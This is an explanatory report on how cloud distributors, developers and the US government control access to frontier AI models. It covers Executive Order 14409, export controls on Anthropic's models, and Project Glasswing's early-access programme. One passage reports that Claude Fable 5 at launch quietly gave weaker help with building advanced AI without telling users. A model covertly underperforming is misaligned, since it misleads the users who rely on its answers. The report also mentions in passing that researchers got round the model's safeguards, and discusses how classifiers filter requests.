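# How governments and cloud distributors control which customers can use frontier AI models

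## How frontier models reach customers through cloud distributors

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually keep the models on servers and sell access to them. The customer sends a request, called a prompt, and gets back an answer, but never receives the model weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. Whoever operates the servers can therefore refuse a prompt, turn a customer away or switch the model off. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, nobody can recall that copy.

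The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A cloud distributor is a cloud company that sells access to the developer's model on its own platform. Amazon does this through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division AWS; Microsoft through Foundry; and Google through Google Cloud. The customer is the person or organisation that uses the model. The US government was not involved in these sales until 2026, when it began to influence when developers release their strongest models and who may use them. It has done this through requests, Executive Order 14409 on reviewing models before release, and, once, in June, a direct order to Anthropic.

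### Two ways to buy the same model

A company that wants to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, can open an account with Anthropic or buy Claude from a cloud company that already runs its databases and bills it monthly. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile of the company, explains that large firms often prefer the cloud because they can use their existing purchasing arrangements. The table compares Anthropic's own service with Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry set their own terms, which may differ in detail.

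| | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the weights | Anthropic, largely on rented cloud hardware | AWS |
| Whose contract applies | Anthropic's | AWS's for the platform, Anthropic's for the model |
| Who sends the bill | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who knows the customer first-hand | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who keeps prompts to the newest restricted-use models | Anthropic, for 30 days | AWS, for up to 30 days |
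| Who can cut off access | Anthropic | AWS or Anthropic |

Anthropic may have a contract with a Bedrock customer while AWS holds the account and the payment record. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists that model as a third-party product offered through AWS's marketplace, and the charge appears on the AWS bill under the developer's name. Anthropic regards itself as the principal in such a sale. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios, for *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), that a company's status as principal depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it on Anthropic's behalf, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Reuters' reading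 of Anthropic's draft share prospectus.

Amazon Bedrock's rules on who can review customers' prompts changed during the year. For older Claude models, Bedrock kept prompts and answers inside AWS. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 arrived in June, customers who wanted to use it had to let AWS send both to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. AWS has since dropped the transfer. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and answers and may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of selling the model, and AWS consults Anthropic before exempting any customer. AWS's reviewers now have to notice any pattern of misuse on Bedrock that builds up over many prompts.

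If a customer's account does not permit review, Bedrock automatically shows the model as unavailable and requests to it fail. AWS (2026) announced at launch that customers can access Fable 5 through either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. It presents Bedrock as the option that keeps data within AWS.

Frontier models often reach customers through a further intermediary. Anthropic also sells through software companies and consultancies, and Sacra lists a $200 million partnership with the data company Snowflake and a plan by the consultancy PwC to package Claude into its work for clients. A person who uses Claude inside another company's product may have no account with Anthropic or a cloud provider. The software firm is the developer's or cloud provider's customer, and only that firm knows who the user is. Any rule about who may use a model then depends on the firm passing it on to its users.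 These firms can also switch to another developer. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

### How much money passes through the clouds

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give the clearest figures. The share of its revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's platforms rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, or about $2.16 billion that year. McEachran reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that the share was 48% for January to September 2026. McEachran sees some progress in reducing dependence, and no single customer now brings in more than a tenth of revenue, but the cloud share has not fallen. Sacra puts total revenue for those nine months at $33.2 billion, so roughly $16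 billion came through cloud distributors. Total revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, though growth had slowed and the company was back to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

Cloud distributors take a cut of the Anthropic sales they handle, which 龙, citing a Reuters estimate, puts at $351 million for 2025, or about 16 cents of every dollar sold this way. Anthropic books the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of some partner sales. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10%. The Reuters estimate is consistent with that range, since $351 million is just under 8% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The difference in method is a reason not to apply the 48% figure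 to OpenAI, whose accounts would show a smaller cloud share for the same sales.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals at once

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had committed up to $40 billion, part of it dependent on performance milestones (Liyanage, 2026, *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO*). Amazon may invest up to $20 billion more. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake at about $74 billion on paper, based on a valuation of Anthropic that has since more than doubled. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

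Anthropic returns much of the money to its distributors by buying computing from them. It has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Rijo (2026) counts at least $269 billion of computing that Anthropic has committed to buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft together. These purchases also make the two sales routes more alike, because a customer who buys directly from Anthropic is probably still using a model that runs in a distributor's data center.

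These investments seem to bring little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares it issues mainly to "strategic business partners" carry no votes except where the law requires them. The clouds' influence comes from supplying the computing and owning the sales channel. Anthropic warns in the draft prospectus, according to 龙, that depending on a few partners could create conflicts of interest, and that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how they allocate computing or promote its products. Google Cloud, for example, sells Claude alongside Google's own Gemini models. Anthropic also presents these relationships as a strength, because the clouds' sales forces reach customers on a scale it thinks no single organisation could easily copy.

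All three clouds still sell Claude. For years, by contrast, Microsoft was the only large cloud company that could sell OpenAI's proprietary models, and it remains OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on leaked accounts. Microsoft's exclusivity has since loosened. Users in a forum thread, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, quote AWS documentation that covers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Bedrock. When more companies sell a model, more companies have to apply any restriction on it, each through its own accounts and access controls.

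### Restricting the model and restricting the customer

There are two ways to keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it: safeguards, which limit what a model will do for any user, and access restrictions, which limit who can use the model. Anthropic used both on 9 June 2026, when it released one underlying model as two products.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It carries classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. They also check for signs of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags an exchange, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's article *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public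 use*. Claude Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations could use it, at first through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Both models had the same price. AWS offered Mythos 5 on Bedrock in a single US region, according to its documentation page *Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic sells two versions because a classifier cannot reliably tell defensive security work from preparation for an attack. A request to find the security holes in a piece of software reads much the same whether it comes from the engineer who maintains it or from someone who wants to break in. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5's classifiers block such ambiguous requests, and that it set them to block many probably harmless ones too, to leave a margin for error. This makes Fable 5 a poor tool for much legitimate security work. With Mythos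 5, Anthropic replaces part of this filtering with knowledge of who the customer is.

A model's safeguards can fail for any customer who learns a jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to do what the safeguards should block. An access restriction fails when the developer admits the wrong organisation, or when an approved one lets someone else in. Even when the restriction works, it limits the benefit to defenders. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry", because most defenders are left without it.

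Safeguards and limits on who can use a model can partly substitute for each other. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said the company released Fable 5 because it had grown more confident in its guardrails, so better safeguards allowed wider access. Days later, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government responded by restricting who could use the model.

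Safeguards can serve purposes other than protecting the public. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with building advanced AI without telling users, who would at least have known if a company had refused them an account. After sharp criticism, Anthropic changed this, and the model now refuses openly or passes the request to a weaker one. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) still objected that a supplier was limiting work that might compete with its own.

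### Where a restriction can take hold

A developer can restrict access to a model before general availability, the point at which anyone who accepts the ordinary terms can buy it. The developer may hold the model back or begin with a limited preview, which is a release to a short list of named customers. OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to trusted partners, which are organisations chosen to use a model early, usually to find and fix security flaws. At this stage the developer can handle most of the restriction itself.

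Once a model is on sale, the seller can set conditions that a person or organisation must meet to use it, known as customer eligibility. The sales route starts to matter at this stage because on a cloud platform the distributor opens the account. A fair number of the customers admitted later break the rules. Sacra, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

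While a customer is using a model, classifiers can block a single request, and reviewers can look for misuse spread over many requests. If these measures are not enough, the only remaining option is to withdraw the model from one customer or from everyone. In June, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order barred foreign nationals and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Nobody had checked nationality when customers were admitted, so customers whom the order did not cover also lost access.

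### Main events, April to December 2026

- **Early April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing partners.
- **Early June:** Anthropic expands Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200.
- **2 June:** The US president signs Executive Order 14409.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- **12 June:** The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
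- **26 June:** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifts the export controls.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own service, with the cloud platforms to follow.
- **Mid-August:** GPT-5.6 Luna, from the family OpenAI first released in limited form, ranks third by usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter.
- **1 September:** Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
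- **26 October:** Anthropic publicly files to list its shares.
- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations.
- **By December:** AWS reviews Fable prompts on Bedrock itself and no longer sends them to Anthropic.

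## Government review before a model is released

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives US officials a way to examine a frontier model before its developer sells it. The order followed alarm over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Most of the order deals with defending computer networks, but Section 3, which is a few paragraphs long, covers new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

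The president gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to carry out Section 3. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, while CISA helps to defend civilian ones. By 1 August, the three agencies had to produce a secret test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary arrangement for seeing new models early.

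### The benchmark and the "covered" label

Under Section 3(a), the agencies test models' cyber abilities on a classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

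Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that companies can decline the programme but not the label. The order attaches no penalty to the label, which identifies models that officials would like to see early and may help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use for their own defence.

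### Thirty days before the trusted partners

Under the voluntary arrangement in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

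Many reports, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead count the 30 days back from public release. The difference can be weeks. OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released the model to everyone on 9 July. If the government had taken a full 30 days under the order's wording, it would have received the model on 27 May, 43 days before the public. Counting back from public release gives 9 June. The order limits the government's head start over partners to 30 days, but it doesn't limit how long partners may have a model before everyone else, so it sets no limit on the total delay.

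The text sets no pass mark, no procedure for extending the review, and no steps to follow if testers find something alarming on the last day. Section 3(c) also rules out a formal veto, since it provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

That clause covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if a review ran past 30 days.

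### What is known of the August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that the three companies had still not seen the details of the final version on the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief the industry (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those at the briefing, but she was unsure whether the text they reviewed was final.

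Outsiders know about the contents from people who attended or heard about it afterwards. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop*, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, state-of-the-art in its capabilities and a risk to national security. The order instead has a cyber threshold and does not mention whether a model is open or closed. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified threshold may settle in practice which models are covered, but then a company has to ask the government whether its model is one of them.

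During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, developers, which use unreleased models in their own work, would have to stop or cut back for up to a month. But the order mentions "insider-risk" only as a condition on the government's access, so the limit could equally apply to officials.

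Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because late training and new safeguards can change how it behaves. But reviewers then find any problems when a delay would harm the developer most.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, and Axios' sources said it explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion fits the administration's wider policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is odd as a security measure, because a check before release matters most for open-weight models, whose weights nobody can recall once they are downloaded. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese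 models that most worry Washington, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies probably would not have volunteered anyway. Some American open-weight developers worry that customers will prefer closed models because they look government-approved.

The White House has not published the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still not public, and Conner (2026) found the same in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October.

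### CAISI's tests and the NSA's

Before the order, the government's main tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, but they covered only some developers and did not provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, the Miami Herald reported. Officials were not then blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, though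 their reviews could affect when and how a model came out.

The order shifted the central role in this work to the NSA. Commerce takes part only as one of the offices that the lead agencies consult, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The spy agencies and Commerce had already disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report from May cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). After the signing, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office responded to the news reports with a *CAISI Letter* (2026).

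CAISI continued testing, and in June its researchers tried both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, which had an interest in saying so, the researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The NSA's benchmark measures how much damage a model could do in an attack, while CAISI was checking how hard it is for a user to get past the safeguards and reach those harmful abilities. A decision about general release requires both kinds of test. It is not public whether the framework divides the work this way, and Axios' sources said only that officials from several offices would take part.

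The NSA also wants to use the models it reviews. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff. So the official who decides which models are covered runs an agency that would benefit from having them early. The order requires rules on how the government may use a model during review, but it is not publicly known whether the framework's rules allow the NSA to use a model for its own work in that time.

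### Which releases went through review

The clearest case of government influence on a release came before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but after it showed the government what the model could do, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI disclosed the partners' participation to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day, after a 13-day preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this sequence. Google announced on 21 July that it had also given the government early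 access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

Much less is public about the releases since August.

| Model | Who could use it at launch | Known reason for a limit or delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (26 June) | A small group of partners, then everyone from 9 July | Government request |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | A small set of vetted organisations | Anthropic's own access policy |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Selected organisations, then paying customers within days | OpenAI's own safety testing |
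| GPT-6.1 | Nobody; OpenAI pulled the release in September | Security worries |
| Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Vetted organisations | Anthropic's own access policy |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Paying ChatGPT users and developers, all on the same day | None reported |

No public account confirms that any model released since August went through the framework, so it is also unknown how long a review takes. In late August, Defense One could not confirm that the programme was fully running or that companies had begun to submit models. The known changes to release terms came from the developers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access through the company's own verification programmes, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 to OpenAI.

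GPT-6 Astra should have been an obvious candidate for review. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The model without those abilities went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users, OpenAI's own developer service and AWS over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

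This looks much like the order's sequence of government first, then partners, then the public. But Anthropic had already released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, before the order, so the resemblance is weak evidence that officials were involved.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both models reached ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its developer service simultaneously. GPT-6.2 Astra is at least roughly as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, judging by British tests, but it had no limited preview. Officials may have reviewed it and been satisfied, or OpenAI may have chosen not to submit it, and outsiders can't tell which.

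### Is the review voluntary?

Under the administration's order, developers may choose to take part, and nothing in Section 3 lets officials license a release. Some lawyers and security specialists think the president could not have gone further. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who said voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" unless Congress acts, because existing security laws offer no obvious basis for making a company submit a model.

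Critics reply that the government does not need to compel submission if it can punish a release. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress and Lawfare articles, argues that the order, the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI's limited preview and the green light together created a licensing system, though no single step did. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best products. Conner's organisation is on the political left and distrusts this president in particular, though he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

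The objection has just as much support on the free-market right. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the system licensing in disguise and thinks it may be worse than open licensing. He compares it with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, a model he also dislikes, but one that follows an established process and relies on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A vetting system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic said it had tested its model with officials before launch and received assurances that it was safe, but the export controls came anyway. It then had to negotiate in private to get them lifted. If that account is right, a developer that cooperates takes on much of the burden of a licence without its protection.

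But cooperation alone does not prove coercion. Developers have their own reasons to want government testers, who know things about attacks that companies do not. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and offered staff to work beside the evaluators and a share of its computing power for testing. It also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which a company that only wanted to avoid oversight would be unlikely to do. However, Anthropic had just been through two and a half weeks of export controls, which made it difficult to offer the government less.

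No developer is publicly known to have refused to submit a covered model. A refusal would be the best test of the White House's description. If the developer released the model on its own schedule and suffered no consequences, the critics' position would be hard to defend. If officials responded by imposing or threatening export controls, the White House's description would be untenable.

The messages between OpenAI and the government in June would show whether the request came with a warning. The framework might show whether officials can ask for more time after 30 days, and what happens if the company refuses. Comparing submission dates with release dates would also help, because a company that regularly holds a finished model until officials signal approval is treating the review as a licence, whatever its legal status. OpenAI appears to have done that once, with GPT-5.6. The critics therefore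 have the better argument about June and July. They have not yet shown that the government held anything back in the autumn, and the release of GPT-6.2 to all paying users on the same day is weak evidence against them.

### Secret tests and secret rules

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then no longer measures ability. A realistic hacking test may also include unpatched flaws in real systems, or methods the NSA itself uses. Attackers could use detailed results to choose which model to steal or jailbreak for a particular task.

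None of this explains why the framework is also secret. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini could not determine whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else.

Most of the critics want the rules published but accept that the test questions can stay secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stricter oversight, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders will not learn the criteria,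 which companies are covered or the reasons for any result. By September, a coalition from left and right was asking for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Allied governments also have a stake because it is unclear whether any of them can qualify as trusted partners, as Axios notes in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

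Some parts of the framework, such as exactly where and how officials store a model, should probably stay private because publishing them would help a thief. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems makes those systems a target. Publishing the definition of a covered model and the steps that follow a bad result would not make theft easier.

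Governments can also publish some results of their cyber tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests in the institute's hardest simulated corporate network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. Publishing such scores lets customers and legislators see how fast the danger is growing without revealing how to carry out the attacks. It also reveals which model is best at hacking, but OpenAI had already announced its own "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra.

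Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, but independent assessors could help without anything being published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do classified work and take no money from the developers. Adding an assessor would take time, which is difficult in a review of at most 30 days, though the centres already have secure buildings, staff and defence contracts.

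## Choosing the customers who get early access

A developer that limits a new model to a few customers usually argues that defenders should have it before attackers do. The argument depends on three claims about the period of restricted access: the model finds serious flaws in software, the people who maintain the software can fix them in that time, and attackers don't yet have an equally good tool. If all three are true, each week of restricted access leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. If defenders can't keep up with the repairs, or attackers already have a tool as good, the restriction mainly keeps a useful product from people who would have paid for it.

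Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began on 7 April with Mythos Preview. Anthropic published much of that evidence itself and has an interest in the programme looking successful.

### Finding the flaws

Some 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about six weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but rated only 1,094 high or critical, so about three in eight of the reports they checked were wrong or overstated the severity.

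Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers, using the public ledger where Anthropic records its open-source findings. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Among the flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

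Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of its findings are real, because the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 247 withdrawn or duplicate reports. That comparison may be unfair to the model, because dismissing a bad report probably takes less time than fixing a good one, and 2,096 more reports were still unresolved. But Garrity's doubts match the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. One of the five findings he received was a genuine vulnerability.

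Even if this count is heavily overstated, many serious flaws remain. It is less clear that defenders needed Mythos Preview to find them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that the model finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details that would settle the matter.

Some results count against him. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That is better evidence of an advantage, but the tests concern attacking networks more than finding bugs to repair.

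### Fixing them in time

By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 flaws that it considered high or critical, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Anthropic noted that maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it was probably unaware of some unannounced fixes. It also acknowledged that it was adding work for already overworked maintainers, and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

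About three months later, little had improved. Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had a fix. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and he could not reconcile that figure with the ledger. He puts the fixed share at 0.8% of all findings, which is a harsh measure because nobody had yet checked most of them. The share is 8% of the roughly 2,500 findings that maintainers had received if we use the ledger's count of fixes, and 17% if we use the dashboard's. More than 23,000 findings had not reached the ledger because people still have to check each one before passing it on.

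Companies that repair their own code do much better. Besides Mozilla, Anthropic cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose latest release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a company's code and proposes repairs. Its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model.

These figures support giving early access to organisations that write important software and employ people who can repair it, much more than they support sending large numbers of reports to volunteers. The Claude Security result suggests that much defensive work doesn't need a restricted model.

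A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Defenders therefore need a head start long enough to find vulnerabilities, fix them and get the updates installed, and a preview of a week or two is very short for that.

### Keeping ahead of attackers

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was quicker, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had already reported on 5 May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities. Later in May, however, Anthropic cited two academic tests of hacking ability on which Mythos Preview still led. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the largest GPT-5.6 model as competitive with Mythos Preview on one of those tests, while producing about a third as much text. Glasswing was then 80 days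 old, less than the 90 days that maintainers customarily get to fix a single flaw.

A rival's model is not necessarily useful to attackers. OpenAI has safeguards against using its models to break into networks, and it said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the argument, because attackers can run them without anyone monitoring their use. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI, known for its open-weight models, presented Kimi K3. According to CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. The comparison was of general performance, so Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking.

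Defenders probably did have a lead, but it lasted months at most, and each stronger model starts a new one. An organisation that needs half a year to act on what it finds gains little from early access.

### Three ways to choose

Developers and officials used three different arrangements in the first half of 2026.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
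| Who decided | Anthropic, in discussion with the US government | OpenAI, after checking applicants | OpenAI proposed customers and the government approved them |
| Number admitted | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 20 companies at the start |
| Main condition | How much harm an attack on the organisation's code could do | Verified identity and defensive use | Never published |

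Anthropic (2026) named eleven Glasswing partners at the launch, including Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft. The last three are the companies that distribute Claude, and they also received the restricted model as defenders. They run software that much of the internet depends on, so they would qualify under almost any sensible test. They also have financial ties to Anthropic.

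The expansion on 2 June added organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose companies and nonprofits in power, water, healthcare and similar fields, and many that maintain code used by others. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the company declined to name the new organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check how well they fit this description.

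Anthropic did not decide entirely on its own who got early access. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by early May the White House had opposed a plan to widen access to Mythos, and Anthropic said the June expansion followed several weeks of close work with the government and others.

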